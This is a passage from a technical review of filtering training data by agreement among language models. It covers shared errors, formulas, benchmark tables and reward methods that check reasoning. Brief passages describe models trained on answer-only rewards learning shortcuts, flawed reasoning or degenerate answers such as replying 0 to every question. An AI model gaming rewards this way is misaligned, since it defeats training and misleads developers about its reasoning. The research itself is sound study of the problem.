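| GPQA | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

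On AIME 2024, the panel chose a right answer for 17 of the 30 problems, which were all the problems where the pool contained one. Self-consistency got 11 right. The panel's lead was smaller on the other benchmarks, and its 2.6-point lead on GPQA could be due to chance. Self-scoring usually did worse than self-consistency.

AIME 2024 has only thirty problems, so the 95% interval for the panel's score is wide, running from 40% to 73%. Qwen3-235B also generated its candidates at a temperature of 0.8, which adds randomness, while the panel members always chose the most likely next token. Some of the panel's lead may therefore come from this difference in decoding settings.

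A bigger complication is that the other models may be better at AIME problems. In a second run, Liu had DeepSeek-V3.2 write the candidates, and a plain vote among its 12 samples scored 63.3%, more than the panel could reach by choosing among Qwen's candidates. When all four models answered AIME 2024 directly, their vote scored 70.0%. Removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised this to 77%, and removing Claude or Kimi lowered it to 50%. Liu acknowledges that the vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal.

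Liu therefore also compared panels of two to four different models with the same number of samples from one model. Liu averaged the single-model results over the four models so that the typical panel member was equally accurate in both cases. The mixed panels did 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, they did between 0.8 points worse and 3.6 points better.

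### A formula for shared errors

For a filter, the worst case is a question on which every model gives the same wrong answer, because even a rule that demands unanimity will accept it. Liu calls the frequency of this case the shared-error floor and calculates it from three measured quantities:

- a, the models' average accuracy
- ρ, the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one model's failure doesn't make another's more likely and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions
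- s, the chance that a model that errs gives the particular wrong answer that other erring models also tend to give.

The calculation assumes that each question has its own difficulty. All models have the same probability of answering a given question correctly, and they succeed or fail independently. That probability averages a over all questions and varies between them (following a beta distribution), with a larger ρ meaning more variation. With k = 1/ρ − 1, the chance that all M models err is

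E = [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)],

and the chance that they all give the same wrong answer is

floor = s^M × E.

For four models with a = 0.7, ρ = 0.3 and s = 0.5, k is 2.33 and the four factors are 0.30, 0.51, 0.62 and 0.69. Each model errs on 30% of questions, but once one has erred, a second errs with probability 51%, because the question is probably hard. Once three have erred, the fourth errs with probability 69%. All four err on 6.6% of questions, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. Multiplying 6.6% by 0.5⁴ gives a 0.41% chance that they agree on one wrong answer, compared with 0.05% under independence.

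The next table gives the four-model panel's measured floors and the formula's predictions. It also shows how often the panel was unanimous and how many of its unanimous answers were wrong.

| Benchmark | Unanimous | Wrong when unanimous | Measured floor | Predicted floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% |
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
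| OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| GPQA | 13.1% | 23.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 29.8% | 14.3% | 15.5% |

Liu describes the floor as near zero on competition mathematics and higher on science. OlympiadBench doesn't fit that description, because its problems are olympiad-level but its floor is higher than GPQA's. The zeros on AIME come from only 60 problems, so the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

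A panel that rarely agrees on a wrong answer can still be a poor filter if it rarely agrees at all. On GPQA, the panel was unanimous on just 26 of the 198 questions, and six of those 26 answers counted as wrong. Those six are only 3% of all the questions, but almost a quarter of what a unanimity filter kept would be mislabeled.

Liu inspected the six errors on GPQA and found that some were not real. Two were correct answers in a form the grading program didn't recognize, and in a third, the models gave an energy of 1,900 kJ per mole where the key gave the same quantity per gram. Others were real shared mistakes. For example, all four models counted 2,500 revolutions of a particle in an accelerator instead of the correct 3,536, because they made the same assumption about how it gains energy.

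The MMLU-Pro figure may be inflated in the same way. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone at 85% on 200 MMLU-Pro questions, but Liu's panel, which includes that model, was right on only 46% of 1,000. The prompts or the grading must have differed a great deal, and a grading failure that affects every model looks the same as a shared error.

### Where the formula can fail

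The formula uses the same s for every question, although some questions have one very tempting wrong answer and others have none. Suppose every model that errs gives the same wrong answer on half of the questions, and no two give the same one on the other half. The average s is still 0.5, but the four models in the example would agree on a wrong answer 3.3% of the time, eight times as often as the formula predicts.

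The prediction can also be too high. With a single s, the predicted floor for MMLU-Pro was 41%. Liu lowered it to the 15.5% in the table by allowing several popular wrong answers per question, with shares s₁, s₂ and so on, and replacing s^M with s₁^M + s₂^M + … .

A related formula predicts how often the panel's vote is right, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. It overestimated accuracy on the hardest sets, predicting 53% on AIME 2025, where the panel scored 43%. This is probably in part because it counts every tie as a win for the right answer. If one model is right and the other three each give a different wrong answer, a real vote would pick the right answer only by chance.

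A developer can take the vote without an answer key, but needs a few hundred questions with a key to use the formula, because all three quantities depend on knowing which answers are right.

### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes. It uses answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong option. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, pairs of wrong models chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

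The rate was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. According to the study's regression, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74% of their shared failures on Helm. Part of this may be a selection effect. A very accurate model gets few easy questions wrong, so its remaining errors are mostly on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Either would make accurate models give the same "wrong" answer, even if accuracy were all they had in common.

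Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, which got credit for mistakes they shared with the model that supplied the key. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost credit when they were right and the key was wrong. A developer who labels training data with a single strong model should expect the same two errors.

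Newer models share mistakes too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If s were 0.87 in the earlier example, the four models would agree on a wrong answer 3.8% of the time instead of 0.41%.

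The 87% is hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how much agreement to expect by chance. If the figure is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, chance alone would make it high. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would average 67%.

A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help when models fail together. But the average model scored only about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15. Weak voters may have lowered the vote's score as much as shared mistakes did. A developer with no answer key also wouldn't know that Gemini was the best choice.

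### When every model is wrong

On 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one model was right. Chen studied questions that every model in a group gets wrong, using up to 67 models from 21 providers. If these make up a share β of all the questions, any method that picks one of the models' answers has an accuracy of at most 1 − β.

Researchers usually report the correlation between pairs of models instead, but with three or more models this doesn't determine β. Suppose that three models, A, B and C, answer four yes-or-no questions:

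| Question | Case 1: models that are wrong | Case 2: models that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two questions and any two models are wrong together on exactly one, so the pairwise correlations are all zero. Yet all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in case 1 and on none in case 2. A majority vote is right on three questions in case 1 but only one in case 2, so a low β doesn't guarantee an accurate vote either.

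Liu derives joint failure from pairwise correlation only by assuming a particular distribution of difficulty. Chen tested a different standard assumption, that a single common factor explains all the correlation. For 67 models on MATH-500, a statistical model based on this assumption predicted that all would fail on 2.1% of questions, but they all failed on 17 of 330, or 5.2%. The prediction was exact for pairs of models and got worse as Chen added models, so the error should matter less for a panel of four.

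The likely reason is that every model gets the same few questions wrong, so adding models hardly helps. If all models miss the same 5% of questions, and each independently misses a fifth of the rest, four models all fail on 5.2% of questions and 67 models all fail on 5.0%.

The grading program may have marked correct answers wrong on some of those questions. A correct answer in a format that the program rejects would count as wrong for every model. The best of Chen's 67 models scored only 83.6% on MATH-500, while a plain vote among Qwen3-235B's samples scored 95.2% in Liu's test.

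Chen's contrast between mathematics and science seems to be the reverse of Liu's. On multiple-choice GPQA, Chen found no question among 130 that all 52 tested models got wrong, while Liu found shared errors on GPQA and almost none on MATH-500. But the two studies measured different things, since a mathematics problem to which four models give four different wrong answers counts towards Chen's β but not towards Liu's floor. In the worked example, all four models got 6.6% of questions wrong but gave the same wrong answer on only 0.41%.

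Multiple choice also makes it very unlikely that every model in a large group is wrong. Even if 52 models guessed blindly among four options, the chance that all would be wrong is about one in three million. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, all models were wrong on 10 of 79 GPQA questions, or 12.7%. Liu describes GPQA as multiple choice, but the answers from the six shared errors are written-out numbers and phrases, so Liu's test may have been closer to Chen's written version.

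A training-data filter that requires unanimity drops a question if four models give four different wrong answers, but keeps it if all four give the same wrong answer.

### Choosing models that differ

If shared mistakes are the problem, choosing models that differ more should help. How much it can help depends on how accurate they are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether a claim is true. Two models that both accept a false claim necessarily agree, so there is no s to consider. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

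p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering the error rates to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors among 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activations. The average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs), and with another type of classifier it was higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%). The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer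 would learn more by testing a pair than by checking whether the models come from the same family.

Chen's results also favor accuracy over variety. Across all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, a majority vote on MMLU-Pro scored on average 10 points lower than the group's best member, and weaker models often outvoted the strongest. Variety helped a little when the models had similar accuracy. In that case, three different models beat three samples from the best model by 2.7 points on average.

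Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose varied models without an answer key. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file compressor. If C(x) is the compressed size of a response x, and C(xy) is the compressed size of x and y joined together, then

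distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two responses each compress to 1,000 bytes. If they compress to 1,100 bytes together, the compressor found nearly all of the second response in the first, and the distance is 0.1. If they compress to 1,700, the distance is 0.7. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the bytes of every response and subtracted the part of the distance they could predict from the shuffled versions, so that differences in length or choice of characters wouldn't count.

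Models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, although the relationship was modest. Tieman and Markou then took the 200 most varied groups of five models and compared them with random groups of equal accuracy. Per 100 questions, with at least three of the five models agreeing:

| | Right | Wrong | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most varied groups | 72.4 | 11.4 | 16.2 |
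| Random groups of equal accuracy | 71.6 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

If a developer used these majorities as labels, the share of wrong labels would fall from 15.1% to 13.6%. This improvement takes little effort, but it leaves most of the shared errors in place. When four of the five models had to agree, the varied groups lost this advantage. They agreed on fewer questions and were right no more often when they did.

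### After models have seen each other's answers

In the studies so far, each model answered alone. Some systems instead let models see earlier answers and try again until they agree. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) examined such a system for medical questions. The system uses eight samples from one small model, Qwen3-8B, instead of eight different models, but the problem it illustrates could arise with either.

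If the eight samples disagree, the system retrieves medical documents, adds them to the prompt along with the earlier answers, and has the model answer eight more times. It stops when all eight answers agree or after eight rounds. The prompt also includes an instruction to answer "towards lower entropy", which amounts to asking for answers that agree.

Agreement can be scored by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, agreement in the first round scored 0.677. Agreement at the end scored only 0.512, mainly because the system keeps going until the samples agree, so nearly every question ends with full agreement. The number of rounds it took to agree is more informative. When all samples agreed in the first round, 13.4% of the answers were wrong, compared with 58.2% when they first agreed in the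 fourth.

Suppose three of five models first answer A and two answer B, but after a discussion all five answer A. A filter that requires 80% agreement would reject the first set of answers and accept the second, although the discussion may have added no information except which answer was more popular. Discussion can improve the answer if a model contributes a good argument or a useful document, but a developer who uses agreement as a filter should record the votes before the discussion starts.

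First-round agreement is also unreliable on hard questions. On MedXpertQA, an expert-level test, the eight samples all agreed in the first round on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

### Looking for unanimous errors without an answer key

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect errors that were unanimous in the first round. They had the model search for evidence against its own answer, then answer again with that evidence in view. On three medical benchmarks, the majority answer changed in 14% to 27% of the cases where it had been wrong and only 3% to 6% of the cases where it had been right. An answer that changes under this test is more likely to be wrong, but for about three quarters or more of the unanimous errors, the test did not change the answer.

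Gorbett and colleagues used contradictions instead. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. Suppose that two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and that in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The contradictions show that the models share an error in at least 6% of the pairs. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept only the false claim, and without the right answer this looks the same as both being correct.

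On three sets of claims about short texts, 8% to 37% of what two models agreed on was false, but contradictions proved only 2% to 11% of it false. Checking for contradictions therefore gives a minimum for the number of shared errors but no useful maximum, because models that never contradict themselves can still share any number of mistakes.

### Training on the answers of other models

Most of these results concern models that answer questions or judge claims, without training on the outcome. Only Liu tested agreement between different models as a filter for training data. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 grade-school problems from GSM8K. Liu then fine-tuned it on up to two solutions per problem whose answers matched a label. The labels came from the model's own majority vote, the consensus of three other models, or the answer key. Liu repeated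 the experiment with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Source of the labels | 1.5B model, MATH-500 | 1.5B model, GSM8K | 7B model, MATH-500 | 7B model, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own majority vote | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Consensus of three other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| True answers | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

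On MATH-500, training the smaller model on labels from other models produced most of the gain that true answers did. Liu attributes this to the other models making different mistakes. But all three of these models were larger than the one being trained, and two specialized in mathematics, so their labels may have been more accurate. For the 7B model, the other models' labels worked no better on MATH-500 than its own.

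Liu ran each version only once, and the three-point advantage for the smaller model amounts to 15 problems. The 7B model also gained less on GSM8K from correct answers than from either kind of vote, which suggests that results varied a lot by chance between runs. Grade-school problems are an easy test for this kind of filter. Liu's stronger four-model panel was unanimous on 93.5% of the GSM8K test questions and wrong on 1.5% of those, so few shared errors could have reached the training data even if the three smaller models were several times worse.

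## Correct answers reached by flawed reasoning

Liu chose training solutions by their final answers, without checking the steps, and most of the other filters work the same way. A solution can reach the right answer despite an invalid step, a missing case or a guess, much as a wrong program can pass all its tests. Better labels don't solve this problem, because the solution's final answer would match even a perfect answer key.

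### Why a vote cannot separate sound from flawed solutions

Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to one question. Fifty reach the right answer through sound reasoning, 20 reach it through flawed reasoning, and 30 reach wrong answers. The right answer wins the vote, so the filter keeps the 70 solutions that reached it, 20 of which (29%) have flawed reasoning.

A stricter threshold doesn't change that figure. A rule that requires a vote share of 60% or 70% keeps the same 70 solutions, and a rule that requires 75% drops the question altogether. No threshold can keep some of the 70 and reject others, because the vote looks only at the final answer, which is the same in all of them. If S sound and F flawed solutions give the winning answer, the flawed share of what the filter keeps is always

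F / (S + F).

Drawing more samples doesn't lower the expected share of flawed solutions among those with the right answer. With 1,000 samples, we would expect about 500 sound and 200 flawed solutions with the right answer, the same ratio as with fewer samples.

Reinforcement learning also treats the 70 solutions alike. GRPO gives each of them a weight of +0.65, whether its reasoning is sound or flawed, and gives each of the 30 solutions with wrong answers a weight of −1.53.

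A threshold can still help indirectly when a developer applies it to many questions. Suppose that on an easier question, 90 of 100 samples reach the right answer, nine of them through flawed reasoning. A 60% threshold keeps both this question and the harder one, giving 160 solutions, of which 18% are flawed. An 80% threshold lowers the flawed share to 10%, entirely by dropping the harder question.

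Agreement can filter out flawed reasoning only if such reasoning is rarer on questions where the samples agree. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found that pattern when they sorted questions by how often a model answered them correctly. Flawed solutions made up the largest share of right answers on the questions the model rarely got right.

### Solutions checked by hand

The most direct evidence comes from people who read the solutions. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested three general-purpose Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and three Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 to 72 billion. They used 100 problems from MATH-500, all 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, and 100 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

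Annotators checked each step of the solutions with right answers for four kinds of error: missing steps, faulty logic, miscalculation, and misunderstanding of a concept or of the problem. They ignored slips that didn't affect the answer and accepted solutions in which the model corrected its own mistake. The false-positive rate is the share of right answers that came with flawed reasoning.

The paper's examples show how a flawed solution can end in the right answer:

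- Llama-3.1-70B answered an AIME problem about overlapping sets in seven steps, each of which only described what it was going to calculate. It then gave the right answer, 245. A blind guess would succeed about one time in a thousand, so the model had probably memorized the answer.
- A Qwen model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way.
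- Asked for the last digit of an enormous tower of powers of 24, a model used a tower of the wrong height. The last digit is 6 for both towers.
- Asked for the largest possible value of an expression, a model found a case where it equals 17 and declared this the maximum. It never showed that larger values were impossible.

Accuracy rose with the number of samples, up to 256 per problem, whether the researchers scored solutions by the answer key or by the annotators' judgments. But the gap between the two measures remained. It also remained when the researchers built solutions step by step with a search algorithm.

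A plain vote could not have closed this gap, but the study's methods might have. They used a reward model, which scores solutions, to weight the votes and then to choose the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer. In principle, that last step can separate sound solutions from flawed ones with the same answer, but the reward model evidently wasn't good enough at telling them apart.

The false-positive rate of the largest Qwen model rose with problem difficulty, from MATH-500 to AIME to Omni-MATH. On AIME, the general-purpose Llama models had higher rates than the Qwen math models, and even Llama-3.1-70B had a higher rate than the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

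Wang and colleagues also compared two small Qwen models on AIME to see whether training with answer-based rewards makes reasoning worse. The model trained this way had a false-positive rate of 25.9%, compared with 16.0% for the standard version. With 90 problems, these rates correspond to seven of 27 right answers and four of 25. Such a small difference could easily be chance, and the models' training also differed in other ways. The comparison does show how flawed solutions can change a ranking, since the model trained with answer-based rewards had more right answers (27 against 25) but fewer sound ones (20 against 21).

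Models that reason at length may do better. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B gave 69 correct answers on AIME, and the annotators found errors in only two of the written solutions. But they read only the final write-ups, not the longer reasoning before them, and many write-ups left out too much to check, so the 3% error rate is a minimum.

### The case for rewarding answers

There is a good argument that answer-based training should still improve reasoning. Sound reasoning usually leads to the right answer and flawed reasoning does so less often, so rewarding right answers should favor sound reasoning on average.

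Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this argument into a theorem about GRPO. Let α be the chance that a sound solution ends in the right answer, β the chance that a flawed one does, and p the share of all samples that are sound. With many samples per question, and with σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average weights are

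sound solutions: (1 − p) × (α − β) / σ

flawed solutions: −p × (α − β) / σ.

If α is larger than β, sound solutions become more likely and flawed ones less likely, even if the model rarely reasons soundly at the start.

In the example with 100 samples, suppose five of the 30 wrong answers came from solutions with sound reasoning, where the model miscopied the final answer. Then 50 of the 55 sound solutions are right, so α is 0.91, and 20 of the 45 flawed ones are right, so β is 0.44. The average weight is +0.46 for sound solutions and −0.56 for flawed ones. The 20 flawed solutions with the right answer still get +0.65 each, but the average for flawed solutions is negative because the other 25 have wrong answers.

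This is compatible with the constant ratio, because the theorem compares all sound solutions with all flawed ones, including those that give wrong answers. If training only removed the wrong answers to this question, the share of samples with sound reasoning would rise from 55% to 71% and stop there. Every remaining solution would reach the right answer, so α and β would both be 1, and the reward would no longer favor sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, which would continue the improvement, but their theorem doesn't prove that it will.

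Learning across questions could lower β. Suppose a model always averages the two speeds in questions like the cyclist's, which is right when the times are equal but wrong when the distances are. Training on a mixture of both kinds penalizes the habit whenever the distances are equal, so the model may learn to check which case applies. But if the training set contains only questions with equal times, training always rewards the habit.

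### When the argument fails

The advantage of sound reasoning depends on how often flawed reasoning also reaches the right answer. The table covers a hypothetical case in which half the samples use sound reasoning and 90% of those reach the right answer.

| Question | Flawed solutions that are right | Average weight, sound | Average weight, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from 0 to 999, blind guess | 0.1% | +0.90 | −0.90 |
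| Four options, blind guess | 25% | +0.66 | −0.66 |
| Yes or no, blind guess | 50% | +0.44 | −0.44 |
| A shortcut that always works | 100% | −0.23 | +0.23 |

When a question has few answer options, the reward still favors sound reasoning, but less strongly, and many guesses earn the full reward. When a shortcut always works, the reward favors the shortcut, because a careful solution has more steps that can go wrong and so earns the reward less often. The tower of powers is a question of this kind, since the wrong height never changes the last digit.

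Filtering by majority vote can also fail because the majority answer may be wrong. In that case, sound solutions almost never match it, so α is close to 0 while β is not, and training makes flawed reasoning more probable. The theorem's conclusion about true answers therefore extends to majority votes only on questions where the majority is right.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not always exceed β. During its original training, a model can learn a false association that happens to produce right answers, and the reward then strengthens that association.

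Reasoning is easier to check in chess than in most mathematics, because a chess engine can verify claims about a position. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained only on outcomes learned shortcuts instead of sound multi-step reasoning, unless they had first learned a structured way to write out their reasoning. The kind of shortcut depended on how much text the model could write. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar case. In one of its tests, another model predicts the answer from the question and the written reasoning.

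### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues also proposed a stricter version of pass@K, which counts only answers. Their CoT-Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K samples has both the right answer and a sound chain of thought. If D of G samples meet both conditions, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Suppose that four of 64 samples have the right answer, but only one of those is sound. Pass@16 is 69%, while CoT-Pass@16 is 25%.

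CoT-Pass@K is relevant to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. Untrained models often match or beat trained ones on pass@K when K is large, which suggests they could already solve the same problems, just less often. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning with true answers. The untrained model caught up on pass@K, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The difference was less clear on MATH-500 and the AMC problems, and the trained model had no advantage on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

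An eight-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. Sometimes accepting flawed reasoning should help the untrained model, which has more flawed solutions with right answers, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain the gap. Rejecting sound solutions is more of a concern, because the definition of sound reasoning requires it to be complete, and the untrained model may lose credit for writing out fewer of its steps.

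### Does the flawed share fall during training?

Wen and colleagues repeated the training of Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO and measured how many of its right answers had sound reasoning. That share rose slowly from the first steps onward, but on hard questions accuracy improved faster. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

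Ding and colleagues found no such improvement in a smaller model. They used Qwen3-32B to judge solutions to DAPO problems, and it found flawed reasoning behind 20% to 40% of the correct answers from three models. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with true answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers reached by flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

Both teams used a model as the judge, and differences between the judges could explain part of the disagreement. The mix of questions also matters, because as a model improves, it starts to get right answers on harder questions, where flawed reasoning is more common. Suppose the reasoning is flawed in 10% of its right answers to easy questions and 40% of its right answers to hard ones. If hard questions go from a fifth of its right answers to two fifths, the overall share with flawed reasoning rises from 16% to 22%. Reasoning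 on each question could get better while the overall share stays the same.

Solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning can also be useful early in training. When Ding and colleagues treated all such solutions as wrong, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with higher accuracy on AIME 2024. Their method, FAPO, is a compromise that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a right answer with flawed reasoning, and −1 for a wrong answer.

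The weight given to flawed solutions depends on the rest of the group. Early in training, a group of 100 samples might include 5 correct solutions with sound reasoning, 20 correct solutions with flawed reasoning, and 75 wrong ones. The average reward is −0.70, so the flawed solutions are above average and get a weight of +1.26. With 50 sound, 20 flawed and 30 wrong, the average is +0.20, and the flawed solutions get −0.23. The model can therefore learn from lucky or incomplete solutions until it produces enough sound ones. FAPO lowered the share of flawed solutions and raised accuracy on AIME and GPQA, but it needs a grader that reads the reasoning, and the grader also makes mistakes.

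### Agreement between the steps

Comparing the reasoning as well as the answers allows two solutions with the same answer to get different scores, which a plain vote cannot do. Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, tested whether solutions that resemble the others are more often sound. They drew 32 samples for each Minerva problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. For each problem where at least five samples reached the correct answer, they compared those samples with one another and picked the most similar to the rest and the least similar. Similarity combined closeness in meaning, measured by a language model, with the number of shared words.

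People then judged 126 such pairs without knowing which solution was which:

| | Most similar | Least similar |
|---|---|---|
| Sound throughout | 47% | 31% |
| Contained an error but corrected it | 31% | 34% |
| Flawed | 22% | 35% |

The largest difference was in self-contradictory solutions, which were 21 percentage points more common among the least similar. Typical solutions were therefore more reliable, but more than a fifth of them were still flawed. A shared error makes solutions look alike, and an unusual but valid method gets a low score.

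Son and colleagues then turned similarity into a bonus called ROAR, which gives extra reward to solutions that resemble the other samples in their group, but only if their answer is right. They audited 100 problems that four trained models had all answered correctly. The share with flawed reasoning was 18% for the model trained with the bonus, 32% for plain GRPO, and 37% for a method that favors solutions unlike the rest.

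The effect on accuracy is less certain. The headline average gain over GRPO across five benchmarks was 6.0 points, but it came from one training run. Over three runs, the average gain was 1.7 points, which is less than the variation between runs. The audit of reasoning also used only one trained model per method.

Judgments of reasoning are uncertain. When GPT-6.1 Sol classified the same solutions under the same guidelines, it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. Like the human labels, its classifications showed the fewest flawed solutions from the model trained with the bonus, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact rates.

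ROAR uses the answer key to decide which solutions can earn the bonus. When Son and colleagues gave the bonus to solutions with wrong answers too, average accuracy fell from 55.5% to 51.9%. A developer who replaced the key with a majority vote would give the bonus to the wrong solutions whenever the vote was wrong.

### CoVo: steps that keep pointing to the same answer

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoVo, a method named after consistency and volatility. Its reward uses the intermediate steps and needs no answer key.

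CoVo samples several solutions to a question and collects their different final answers. It then divides each solution into steps. At the start and after each step, it measures how probable the model would find each of those answers if it had to answer at that point. The distance to an answer is

distance = −(average log-probability of the answer's tokens, given the question and the steps so far),

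so the answer the model finds most probable has the smallest distance.

Consistency is the fraction of these points at which the solution's own final answer is the closest. Volatility measures how late in the solution another answer was still closer. Suppose there are ten points, numbered 0 to 9, and another answer is closer at points 0, 1 and 3. Consistency is 7/10, and volatility is 3/10 because point 3 is the last point at which another answer was closer.

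Zhang and colleagues found that solutions with right answers tended to settle on them early, while solutions with wrong answers wavered for longer. This can help a right answer in the minority. If five solutions waver before reaching a wrong answer and three move steadily to the right one, CoVo can give the three a higher reward, whereas a majority vote would give them no reward.

But the main part of the reward can't separate sound from flawed solutions with the same answer, because CoVo averages over all solutions that share a final answer and gives each of them the result. In the example with 100 samples, the 50 sound and 20 flawed solutions would all get the same amount. CoVo also adds a bonus for less predictable steps, which differs between solutions but is meant to encourage variety.

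Volatility also has little effect on CoVo's reward. CoVo represents each solution as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. It adds the arrows of solutions that reach the same answer and divides the length of the sum by the number of arrows. If the solutions all have the same volatility, the reward is their average consistency, even if they all waver until late. Differences in volatility can lower it by at most about 12%.

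Even if each solution were scored separately, consistency would measure how early and how firmly the model settles on an answer, not whether the reasoning is valid. It can expose some solutions that contradict themselves, but not a coherent mistake. If a solution to the cyclist problem begins by averaging the speeds, every later step points to 20 km/h, and the solution can have perfect consistency. A solution that starts the same way but corrects the mistake and reaches 15 km/h would score lower. So might a careful solution whose answer becomes clear only at the end. A memorized answer could score perfectly without any valid steps, because the model would assign it the highest probability from the start.

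The paper's main results measure the accuracy of answers, so they can't show whether the reasoning became sounder. After training with CoVo, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% on MATH-500, compared with 67.8% after training on majority votes and 67.4% after GRPO with true answers. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the figures were 51.2%, 51.0% and 51.8%. CoVo's advantage over majority votes was two problems out of 500 for Qwen and one for Llama.

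Zhang and colleagues present CoVo partly as a defense against models that earn the reward by answering 0 to every question. But if every sample answers 0, their formula gives a consistency of 1, because there is no other answer that could be closer at any point. The protection must therefore come from the bonus for less predictable steps, which is meant to keep the samples from all reaching the same answer.

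## Panels of graders and automatic labels for proofs

Graders read the whole solution instead of comparing final answers, so they can catch flawed reasoning and judge work that has no final answer, such as a proof. They also make mistakes, and a common remedy is to take the majority verdict of several graders. This helps less the more often the graders make the same mistakes, as is also true of majority votes among models that solve the questions.

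### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tests a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The main test had 1,000 sentence pairs. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. Individual models matched that label 64% to 72% of the time.

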